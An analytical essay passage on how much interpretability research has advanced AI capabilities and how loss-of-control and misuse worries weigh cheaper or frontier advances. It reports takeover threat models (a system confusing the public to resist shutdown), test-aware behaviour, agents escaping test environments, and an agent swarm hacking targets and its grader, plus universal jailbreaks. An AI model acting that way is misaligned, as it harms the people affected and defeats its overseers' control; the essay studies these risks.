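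Nothing has replaced attention in general-purpose language models, but many now use less of it. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified H3's layout and used a version of the induction-head task to show that earlier state-space models lacked a way to select which tokens to remember based on their content. Mamba generates text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. Several large recent models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a relative of state-space models that also keeps a fixed-size summary. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies several such hybrids, including Kimi Linear and versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 397 billion parameters. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), ordinary attention still looks up the information in these hybrids, while the linear layers help determine what it looks for.

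The savings depend heavily on the length of the text. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) compares a Transformer with a Mamba-style copy distilled from it, letting each process as many texts at once as fit in a chip's memory. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, the copy ran at 0.66 times the Transformer's speed. It was slightly faster than the Transformer at 2,000 tokens and 8.5 times as fast at 16,000.

Most of this would probably have happened without the work on induction heads. Linear attention and state-space models both existed before the 2022 paper, and Fu and colleagues name linear attention as an inspiration for H3. Interpretability added a diagnosis and a quick test. An engineer can train a two-layer model on an artificial recall task in a tiny fraction of the time a real language model takes, and discard designs that fail. The test has arguably stayed in use longer than H3 itself. Ku and colleagues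 cite later work with artificial tasks as a motivation for mixing different layers in StripedHyena 2, though they compared the actual layouts by training models on DNA.

### Attention sinks, outliers and register tokens

Work on attention sinks is a more direct case, because researchers looked inside models that were failing and found a repair. A head turns its match scores *s* into weights with the softmax function:

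*weight on token j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₘ)

The sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to, so the weights always add up to 1. Even when none of those tokens is relevant, the head's attention has to go somewhere. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in language models much of it goes to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are.

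This explained why models produced nonsense when engineers tried to save memory by keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. A running model normally stores them for all earlier tokens, and in a long conversation they fill up the memory. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, its perplexity (lower is better) was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

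With this change, models ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens, up to 22 times as fast as with the only other workable method, which recomputed the recent window for every new token. The models still cannot use text they have discarded. The method lowers running costs and needs no retraining, so anyone can apply it to a model they have downloaded. MIT HAN Lab, which made the discovery, reports that widely used software from Hugging Face and Nvidia now includes the mechanism.

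Attention sinks also matter for compression. Engineers shrink models by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, and a few extreme values can ruin it. In an informal study of a small language model, Dial reports an activation at the first position that reached about 3,000. If the 256 levels of an 8-bit number must cover −3,000 to 3,000, neighbouring levels are about 24 apart, and an ordinary activation of 2 or 3 rounds to zero.

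One remedy is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax function:

*weight on token j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(*s*ₘ))

The weights can now add up to less than 1, so a head can ignore every token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports an experiment in which this change cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3% and made the model robust to 4-bit storage, which takes a quarter of the memory of 16-bit storage. But in Xiao and colleagues' own test, models with this change still relied on several early tokens, whereas one extra token, trained to serve as the sink, was enough. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a variant in which each head learns its own number in place of the 1.

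This kind of change requires training from scratch, so it does nothing for models that people have already downloaded.

Others would probably have made these findings soon anyway. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation researchers had made similar observations, and that one of these observations had led to the proposal to add 1 to the denominator. All of this work dates from about the same year, so others might have found the same repair within months.

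Another remedy is a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so that the output can drop to near zero when it isn't useful. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 variants at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79 while adding only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 400 million ordinary parameters reduced it only to 5.96. A larger gate raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. The share of attention on the first token fell from 47% to 5%, and scores on very long texts improved by more than 10 points. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

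Gates also made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate of a 48-layer model raised its perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. Failed runs are most expensive for developers who train the largest models, so gating is more likely than streaming to have helped advance the frontier. Su and colleagues report that Alibaba adopted the design in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. But in Qiu and colleagues' longest training run, on a smaller model, the gate improved perplexity by only 0.05, and their experiments do not establish how the benefit changes at frontier scale.

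It is harder to say how much interpretability contributed. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Earlier researchers studied attention sinks, theorized that heads need a way to do nothing, and proposed a gate for attention on that basis. Qiu and colleagues, however, picked their best version by comparing scores and then studied the model's internals to explain the result, so some of the understanding came after the improvement.

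Hobbyists have also taken up the idea in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes an entry with a gate that lets attention heads do nothing and greatly reduces the attention sink. In May 2026, djdumpling reported in *modded nanoGPT WR* that a different gate, found after dozens of failed experiments, had cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

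Image models have sinks too, usually on patches of plain background. Engineers found that they could add register tokens, extra positions that correspond to no part of the image, to serve as sinks instead. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts register tokens among the improvements that interpretability has produced.

### Using a model's internals to train and steer it

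In all of these cases, researchers learned something about models and then changed the design, but developers can also use a model's internal signals directly. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, could supply part of the reward during training, for example by detecting when the model has low confidence in a factual claim it generates. Developers could also choose training examples by which features the examples activate in the model, or trace a model's mistakes to the training examples that most influenced them.

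Steering could also draw out abilities that a model already has. For example, a developer might build a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations when it works step by step and when it answers at once, then add the vector whenever the model should reason. Studies of fine-tuning give some reason to expect this to work, since they suggest that further training mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. If a steering vector could replace an expensive round of training, it might mainly help people using older open-weight models, because a leading developer's usual training may already bring out the ability.

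Such a method counts as spillover only if it outperforms the ordinary alternatives given the same resources, including those used to build the interpretability tools. Comparing the steered model with an unmodified one is not enough, because a better prompt or brief fine-tuning might do as well. In early 2025, methods based on interpretability generally did not outperform methods that ignore a model's internals. Potts thinks research on the causes of models' behaviour has already improved steering, but the improved steering may still work less well than ordinary training.

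### The dispute over the record

Potts, who works at Stanford University, wrote the essay for a meeting of interpretability researchers organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. It replies to critics who think the field has achieved little. Besides register tokens and steering, the essay's list of achievements includes H3 and a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time. Two researchers found the classifier using a new method for seeing which parts of an image a network relied on. Potts adds that all major innovations in AI depend on extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. Much of that analysis is informal and mixed with trial and error, but Potts still counts it as interpretability.

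A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagrees. The commenter writes that authors have credited interpretability for their advances before, but knows of none that contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working at larger scale. Other sceptics make the narrower claim that any major contribution from interpretability would have happened anyway.

The commenter's claim is weaker now than when they made it, apparently before gated attention and learned sinks appeared in large models. The narrower claim holds up better, because a widely used method may still have been easy to find by other means.

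Much of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. The table applies three definitions to four improvements. The first counts only work that reverse-engineers the mechanisms in a trained model, such as the work on induction heads. The second, used so far, counts any research that explains behaviour from internal computations, and the third is Potts's definition.

| Improvement | Reverse-engineering of mechanisms | Explanation from internal computations | Any analysis of how networks learn and behave |
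|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | In part, through the test tasks | In part | Yes |
| Keeping the first tokens in memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gated attention in Qwen models | No | In part, since some analysis followed the gain | Yes |
| Better encodings of word position | Doubtful | In part | Yes |

Few contributions are on record under the first definition. The second yields a modest list, mostly of practical benefits. The third counts nearly every deliberate improvement in AI, which makes spillover enormous almost by definition. It may fairly describe how engineers work, but it does little to help an interpretability team decide whether to publish, because the team needs to know what its own result would add to the informal analysis that engineers would do anyway.

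Potts and the sceptics also have different reasons to care. Potts counts improvements to models in the field's favour and argues that researchers should aim for more of them, while someone worried about loss of control might count the same improvements against it. Potts acknowledged in August 2025, a month before Anthropic published its tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the field still had no success story in safety.

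Both sides could be missing indirect influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* teaches induction heads as a landmark, and engineers who learn the concept may design better models years later without citing anyone. Dial's study of the extreme activation shows how close interpretability and capabilities work can be. Dial also wrote the post about the speedrun, and says that working on capabilities gives the strongest feedback for building intuition about models. Each kind of work evidently influences the other, but nobody has measured by how much.

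Citations are a poor guide to how much interpretability research has contributed to capabilities. A paper may cite this research because it suggested the design, or only because it is useful background for the introduction. The Hyena paper thanks several interpretability researchers for inspiring work, but this does not establish what its designers would have built without that work.

The best measure of a contribution is how much sooner it produced a gain than other work would have. Suppose a finding cuts the cost of running a model by 20%, and other engineers would have made the same cut six months later. The direct spillover is 20% of six months' running costs, however long the method stays in use. For attention sinks, the near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that the delay without interpretability research would have been short. For H3, the strong result of the older hybrid suggests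 that much of the gain was already achievable. Neither inference is certain, but both point to a smaller counterfactual contribution than the headline figures of 22 times and 100 times imply.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" gives a more general reason to expect little spillover. It holds that simple systems given more computation always end up beating systems that people have customised with their own knowledge. If interpretability leads to customised designs, scale will make them obsolete. The commenter who doubted H3 cites this argument and thinks it applies to nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks.

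Ku and colleagues, who are promoting their own architecture, concede that remarkably few proposed architectural changes have delivered consistent gains at scale. They list three groups of exceptions: changes that reduce the memory attention needs, changes that keep the numbers inside a model stable and free of harmful outliers, and changes that add capacity or improve recall over long texts.

Potts rejects the premise that interpretability must lead to customised systems. Potts's example is positional encoding, which a Transformer uses to track word order. Early models gave each position in a text its own fixed code, which worked badly for long texts. Researchers studied what models had learned about position and developed schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts thinks more computation would not have fixed the old scheme. The commenter also names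 positional encodings as an exception to the rule, along with attention itself and two techniques that keep deep networks trainable. The two therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether the research behind these advances should be called interpretability.

Potts's answer refutes the claim that insight never lasts. Gated attention is a good recent example, because it contains no human knowledge about language and helps a model tolerate more aggressive training. But Potts does not show that such findings are common. For every design that lasted, as positional encoding did, many others looked promising in small models and then disappeared.

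The bitter lesson is a stronger reply to the worry that interpretability research will advance the frontier than to the worry that it will make capable models cheaper. It predicts what happens as computation grows, and computation grows fastest at the leading developers. If a clever design helps only until the next tenfold increase in computation, a leading developer soon abandons it, but a developer on a fixed budget can keep using it for years. This fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that better techniques matter more below the frontier than at it.

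Some savings matter even if they do not carry over to larger models. Xiao and colleagues' method works on existing models. Even if the next generation of models had no attention sinks, the method would still make the models people have already downloaded cheaper to run on long conversations, and those models keep whatever abilities they have. The bitter lesson is therefore no reason to expect this kind of spillover to be small.

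Interpretability research could still contribute little to capabilities, because engineers may find the same savings without understanding how models work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described an experiment in which AI agents spent two weeks trying to improve the method that updates a model's parameters during training. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took around 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Their best result reached the target performance in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. That is a lot of computation for a small gain, but such searches are likely to get cheaper. Interpretability findings would then save less time compared with blind search, unless the agents use those findings to decide what to try.

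## Why concern about loss of control gives most weight to frontier advances

Interpretability research has probably contributed only modestly to capabilities so far, but even a modest contribution could do harm if it brought an uncontrollable AI system closer. People who fear that outcome tend to worry about findings that help the leading developers, and much less about findings that make existing models cheaper. Their view rests on four claims:

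1. The first AI systems that people cannot control will appear at the frontier.
2. Researchers need time before then to learn how to make such systems safe.
3. A finding that advances the frontier shortens that time.
4. A finding that only makes weaker systems cheaper does not create a system that could escape control.

Few people state all four together. The first two belong to a wider debate about how fast AI companies should go, in which spillover from interpretability is a side issue. Safety researchers have argued about the third since at least 2023. The fourth is the weakest and usually goes unstated.

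### Where uncontrollable systems would appear first

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 about the risk of an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals are in charge, and anyone who wants to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

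An AI system would need considerable skill to get into that position. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano described a system that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could confuse the public about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. It could also recognise tests and behave differently in them, as current models already do to some extent. These abilities tend to grow with general capability. If they depended only on general capability, the first claim would be true almost by definition.

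Christiano also expects the leading systems to improve very quickly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thinks a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, would quite likely produce systems that people cannot control. Such an explosion would presumably start at the companies with the best models and the most computation. This is a change of view for Christiano, whom Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually.

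The main objection is that control also depends on how careful the developer is. A careless company with the second-best model could lose control of it before a careful company loses control of the best one. The incidents of 2026 do not settle this. The agents that escaped from test environments belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both at the frontier, but those companies probably run more agents than most, and a developer with weaker monitoring might not notice an escape.

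It is also unclear whether the model best at AI research would be best at everything a takeover requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, considers a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities lag. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. If he is wrong, the frontier could advance a long way in mathematics and programming before anyone faced an uncontrollable system.

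### What the remaining time is worth

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used it for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims people intend. Amodei is concerned partly because AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

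Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants laws that slow development, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Amodei thinks time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He says the pause people proposed then made little sense because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

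This has a consequence for spillover that Amodei does not draw. Suppose models become worth studying at one level of capability and uncontrollable at a higher one. A one-time efficiency gain before models reach the first level brings both dates forward by about the same amount, so the period between them stays about the same length. Once models worth studying exist, a gain brings only the second date forward and shortens that period by the full amount. So if Amodei is right about current models, a frontier-advancing finding shortens the time for safety research more now than it would have in 2023. This reasoning leaves out theoretical work, which can make progress without advanced models.

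People who expect slower progress see less urgency. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. A finding that brings dangerous systems one month closer shortens the remaining time by less than 1% if they are thirteen years away, but by 8% if they are one year away.

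Still, a 20% chance of such a large change within about two years is not reassuring, and the two agreed that the world needs a plan in either case. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. If powerful systems turned out benevolent without much further work, researchers would need little extra time.

Christiano's own account of how alignment might succeed raises another doubt. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. If they do most of the important work, a month of human research beforehand is worth less. But people would then need time during the explosion to check their solutions, and better interpretability would help with that.

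### Whether good interpretability would bring the date closer

The safety researcher Nate Soares supports interpretability research and wants the field to grow. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argues that success would create a problem, because people who understand modern AI systems better will plausibly also find ways to improve them. Soares guessed at the time that the field was not yet close to insights that would do this on a significant scale. But he expected that a field that understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety would hit "serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", so he thought researchers would eventually have to work in private.

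On this view, the limited spillover so far is not very reassuring. Interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities because it had not yet explained much, in which case it had also contributed little to safety.

An interpretability researcher who signs as Lucius has similarly argued that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it about equally. Lucius thinks proper alignment probably requires enough understanding to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C, without any training. Someone who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, since developers found today's designs largely by guesswork and probably missed the best ones. Lucius compares this to quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both reactors and bombs.

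Rough proportionality alone does not establish Soares's conclusion. If safety benefits and capability gains both grow in proportion to understanding, their ratio stays the same. So if the benefit outweighed the harm when the field was weak, it still does when the field is strong, unless a given capability gain has become more harmful. Concluding that the danger arrives first also requires assuming that safety benefits come late. This might be true of detecting deception, because a detector that a clever model can evade may be worth very little, whereas a partial understanding of training can still save money.

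But some safety benefits have come early. Anthropic's researchers used steering vectors made from a few pairs of prompts to find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. They did this while still far from understanding the model well enough to write it by hand, and the discovery did not obviously make the model more capable. The balance of safety benefit to capability gain probably also varies by topic. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers can use what they learn about plans to improve the AI's planning.

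How much developers will need interpretability is also uncertain. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that they would need it much, because most advances apart from scale seemed to come from people tinkering with designs to see what worked. Another researcher replied that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, which might push developers to look for ideas in interpretability. AI agents have since begun to do some of the tinkering, which may reduce this pressure.

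The usual reply to Soares is that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so the field can hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that uncontrollable systems are five years away, that interpretability produces 1% as much capability progress as all other research, and that it accounts for a fifth of all safety progress. Without interpretability, those systems would arrive about 18 days later, but the world would lose the equivalent of a year's safety work.

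This reply relies on averages, but a single finding can be worth far more than the average. At the growth rates used earlier for a leading developer, a one-time efficiency gain must be about 3.5-fold to bring a capability six months closer, and about 12-fold to bring it a year closer. Mckernon and Shovelain cite the Chinchilla work on dividing computation between model size and training text as an insight into language models that led directly to better ones. Its 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023 would be worth a little over six months. But the finding came from comparing the performance of many trained models and did not require explaining what happened inside them, so it does not count as interpretability in the sense used here. Hyena's 1.25-fold gain would be worth about a month, if it held at the frontier at all. An interpretability finding would have to be far more valuable than any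 on record to leave safety researchers with a year less to do their work.

Even a large acceleration might be acceptable if the interpretability tools were good enough. Another commenter on Soares's post preferred a world in which everyone could look inside their models, even if capabilities were six months further ahead after five years. With 54 months left instead of 60, safety researchers would have to be about 11% more productive to get the same amount done. Good tools could plausibly make them that much more productive. But if only a year remained, losing six months would require them to be twice as productive. Interpretability is unlikely to speed up capabilities that much in a year, but the argument still depends heavily on when people expect dangerous systems to arrive.

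Counting researchers also leaves out indirect effects. Much interpretability research is done at leading AI developers, where it may help attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole AI field, but thinks it can also pull its competitors towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this influence does not justify the acceleration, because he considers the practices that Anthropic wants others to copy inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, interpretability research that strengthens Anthropic's position has a drawback that no list of technical findings would include.

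### How cheaper systems speed up frontier research

Contrary to the fourth claim, someone who fears loss of control has reason to care about a finding that halves the cost of training small and mid-sized models, even if it does nothing for the largest training runs. Developers use smaller models to work out how to build bigger ones, and cheaper experiments let them try more ideas for the next frontier model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

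Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect. They treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, experiments and AI agents. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one of these inputs raises total effort by that input's share of spending. An input with a share *S* that grows by a factor *m* therefore multiplies effort by roughly

*m*^*S*

Suppose half of a developer's research spending goes on experiments, and the finding lets it run twice as many for the same money. Research effort then rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The paper's rough calibration implies that in the long run 1% more effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, so algorithms eventually become 41% more efficient than they would have been. If the discoveries from this extra effort work in the largest runs, a finding with no direct use at the frontier could bring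 the leader's next capability up to 1.7 months closer, compared with 3.3 months for a doubling of efficiency that worked directly at the frontier.

Lower running costs have a similar effect through AI agents that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues model the amount of AI research labour as

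*N* = *K* × e^(*γI*)

where *K* is the computation available to run the agents, *I* is their score on Epoch AI's capability index, and *γ* measures how far a better score makes up for running fewer agents. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.15 to 0.3. If running costs halve, the same budget buys twice as much *K*. To get the same increase from a better model, its score would have to rise by ln 2 / *γ*, which is between 2.3 and 4.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so halving the cost of running a model could add as much research labour as two to five upgrades of that size.

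That comparison is rough. Cunningham and colleagues note that the estimates of *γ* are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Also, a thousand copies of a model may all fail to produce the same good idea. The saving matters most when it applies to the leaders' best models, though older ones can probably handle some routine research.

Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research again. The strength of this loop, *ℓ*, is the product of three quantities: the long-run return to research effort (about 1), the proportional increase in research effort from each point on the index, and the number of points gained each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7 (around 6.5 points). If *ℓ* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers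 or training compute. With these estimates, *ℓ* exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but that the return has been rising. At 9%, *ℓ* is about 0.6.

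A loop of that strength does not make acceleration self-sustaining, but it does amplify any initial improvement. Measured in logarithms, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, so the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original. The 41% gain from cheaper experiments would eventually grow to a factor of 1.41^2.5, or about 2.4. The 2.5 and 2.4 figures follow from the paper's calibration but do not appear in it, and the full effect might not build up before dangerous systems arrive.

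Bottlenecks could make the effect much smaller. If agents can do little without experiments to run, cheaper agents will mostly wait for computer time, and only cheaper experiments will help. One study tried to measure how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other, but its findings were inconclusive. A shortage of training compute could matter too. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

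*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. When *A* is already greater than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Returns may also diminish quickly as agents use up the easy improvements.

These are good reasons to doubt any particular number, but they do not justify the fourth claim. Developers have used most of their research compute for experiments, which they would hardly have done if experiments did little to improve later models. Anyone who wants to ignore the effect of reducing the compute that experiments need has to show that something else is limiting research.

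Interpretability could also improve the agents' research directly. Mckernon and Shovelain worried in 2023 about models that can explain their own workings, because GPT-4 had already explained the behaviour of individual neurons in the much older GPT-2. They thought a model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself rapidly. AI agents now do real research on training methods, partly by trial and error. A tool that showed why an experiment had failed could save them many runs, even if it was built only to help people check models for misalignment.

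### More developers and less room to slow down

Lower costs can also increase the risk by letting more developers build powerful systems. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that as costs fall, a less careful developer could eventually afford to build an uncontrollable model. If each developer who builds a sufficiently powerful system has an independent 2% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five developers (1 − 0.98^5) and 64% with fifty.

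Developers' chances of losing control are not really independent. Developers copy one another's training methods, so they may share mistakes, and they can also share safety methods. Later developers may face better defences, because the first ones can use their systems to protect everyone else. If the first developer loses control irreversibly, it hardly matters how many others would have followed. The number of developers matters most in the more hopeful case, where the leaders keep control of their own systems and the danger comes from someone with fewer resources or less patience.

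Amodei's fear of swarms suggests another exception to the fourth claim. Running costs limit how many agents a developer can operate at once, and a large group might get around safeguards that would stop a few. A finding that made a model ten times cheaper to run would leave each agent as capable as before but could make the group harder to control. Nobody has established how much the size of a swarm matters compared with the ability of its members.

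Finally, the spread of methods makes it harder for a leader to slow down. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety before its competitors catch up. That margin shrinks if a published finding helps competitors more than it helps the leader, or if someone steals the leader's methods. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, because an adversary with stolen models or methods could race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

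Christiano, a prominent advocate of the loss-of-control view, counts diffusion as part of the danger. He was talking about the companies' own methods for training frontier models, so his reasoning extends to an interpretability result only if the result would help someone build or run such a model.

### The version of the argument that holds up

People who fear loss of control have good reason to give most weight to findings that directly advance the frontier. Such a finding shortens the time for safety work whatever other developers do, and does so in fewer steps than a saving that must first be used for experiments or reach a competitor. The case is strongest for someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years and thinks today's models are already worth studying. It is weaker for someone with Erdil's median date, who can accept a month's acceleration in return for a fairly small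 improvement in safety tools.

People concerned about loss of control still cannot dismiss a finding just because it fails on the largest models. They also need to ask whether leading developers could use it to run more experiments or more research agents. A general method that halves the cost of small training runs would probably help them do this. Lower costs also matter when existing systems are already close to being uncontrollable, because more people can then run those systems, or run them in larger swarms. They matter too when a leading developer is relying on its head start to make time for safety.

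In the invented case of the open-weight model with useless parameters, the finding still does little to bring loss of control closer if the model is far from able to escape control and the leaders would not use it in their research. But if the leaders run thousands of experiments on models of that size, the saving lets them run more, and *F*, the harm from advancing the frontier, is no longer close to zero.

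## Why concern about misuse gives most weight to falling costs and diffusion

The saving in the invented case would worry someone who fears misuse even if no leading developer used it. This worry rests on four premises. A dangerous capability does more harm as more people get it. Most people who would use it for harm have little money, so high costs keep many of them out. A developer's safeguards restrict people who use its model as an online service, but not people who have the weights. And defenders need the critical period to prepare before the capability spreads. If all this is true, a finding that makes an existing capability cheaper can do harm by adding attackers and leaving defenders less time.

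Most of these premises come from governance researchers. Heim and Pilz expect misuse and accidents to become more likely as dangerous capabilities spread, and they argue that society's ability to limit the damage depends on how long the critical period lasts. The premise about weights comes from AISI. The premise about small budgets is partly an inference from what governance and security writers say about who the attackers are. These authors write about AI models in general, so applying their premises to interpretability is a further inference.

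Interpretability researchers have drawn attention to a narrower danger. Barez and colleagues call their field's methods "inherently dual-use", but their examples are of attackers who get around a model's safeguards, plant false information in it or steer it towards harmful behaviour. None involves the cost of running a model. In an online debate about the field, one participant imagined researchers turning a network into a leaner, faster program, but worried that developers would then build an even bigger AI.

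### Who the attackers are and what stops them

The policy research organisation GovAI is mainly concerned with misuse by groups other than governments. Its *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes extreme misuse by such groups, especially cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as an urgent concern. Most of these groups have far less money than a state, but some are not poor. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes cyber attackers ranging up to quasi-state campaigns. An underground economy supports them by selling access to hacked networks, payment services and cyberweapons. Saxe thinks a cheap open-weight model could transform much of this activity, because one person could manage a team of hacking agents and check on them only occasionally.

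Most attackers may have small budgets while a few rich groups do most of the damage. In that case, lower costs would add many attackers but proportionally less damage. But when an attack could kill a great many people, a single poor and determined group might be enough to cause severe damage.

The premise about safeguards holds for only some of them. GovAI's report covers filtering the training data, further training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before deployment. Monitoring and access control work only while someone trustworthy runs the model, but filtering the training data affects the model wherever it runs. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that developers can release a content filter with the weights, but that anyone can trivially switch it off.

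Safeguards on hosted models are imperfect too. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* reviews the available methods and finds none fully reliable. Some prompts, called universal jailbreaks, defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. According to The Next Web, Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them that work on Grok 4.5, made by xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google. A closed model has the advantage that its developer can fix it after such a discovery.

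Many people who use open-weight models also run them on somebody else's servers. The owner of those servers could monitor them, but in practice may not notice much. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no provider's safeguards stopped Epoch AI's attacks on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer. They had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. If a finding let the same model run on an attacker's own computer, no provider would have even a chance to notice.

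### How many more people could pay

A small model makes the premise about budgets more precise. Let *N* be the number of malicious actors who can pay for an attack that costs *c*, and suppose that

*N* = *K* × *c*^(−*a*)

where *K* sets the overall number of such actors and *a* measures how strongly that number depends on cost. Halving the cost multiplies *N* by 2^*a*. That is 1.4 if *a* = 0.5, 2 if *a* = 1 and 4 if *a* = 2. A high value of *a* means that many would-be attackers have budgets just below the current cost.

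Compute is only part of what an attack costs. The Firefox attacks took about $1,000 of compute each, but Ament and colleagues first spent over $100,000 on experiments and preliminary tests, and they had the skill to run them. A real attacker also has to get victims to visit the malicious website. If compute makes up a share *s* of the total cost, halving the price of compute multiplies the number of attackers by

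(1 − *s*/2)^(−*a*)

| Compute's share of the total cost | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

If compute is a tenth of the cost, halving its price adds at most 11% to the number of attackers in this table. But compute's share of the cost could rise quickly. If one skilled group sells its finished tools to others, the buyers avoid most of the development cost, and compute may then be their largest remaining expense.

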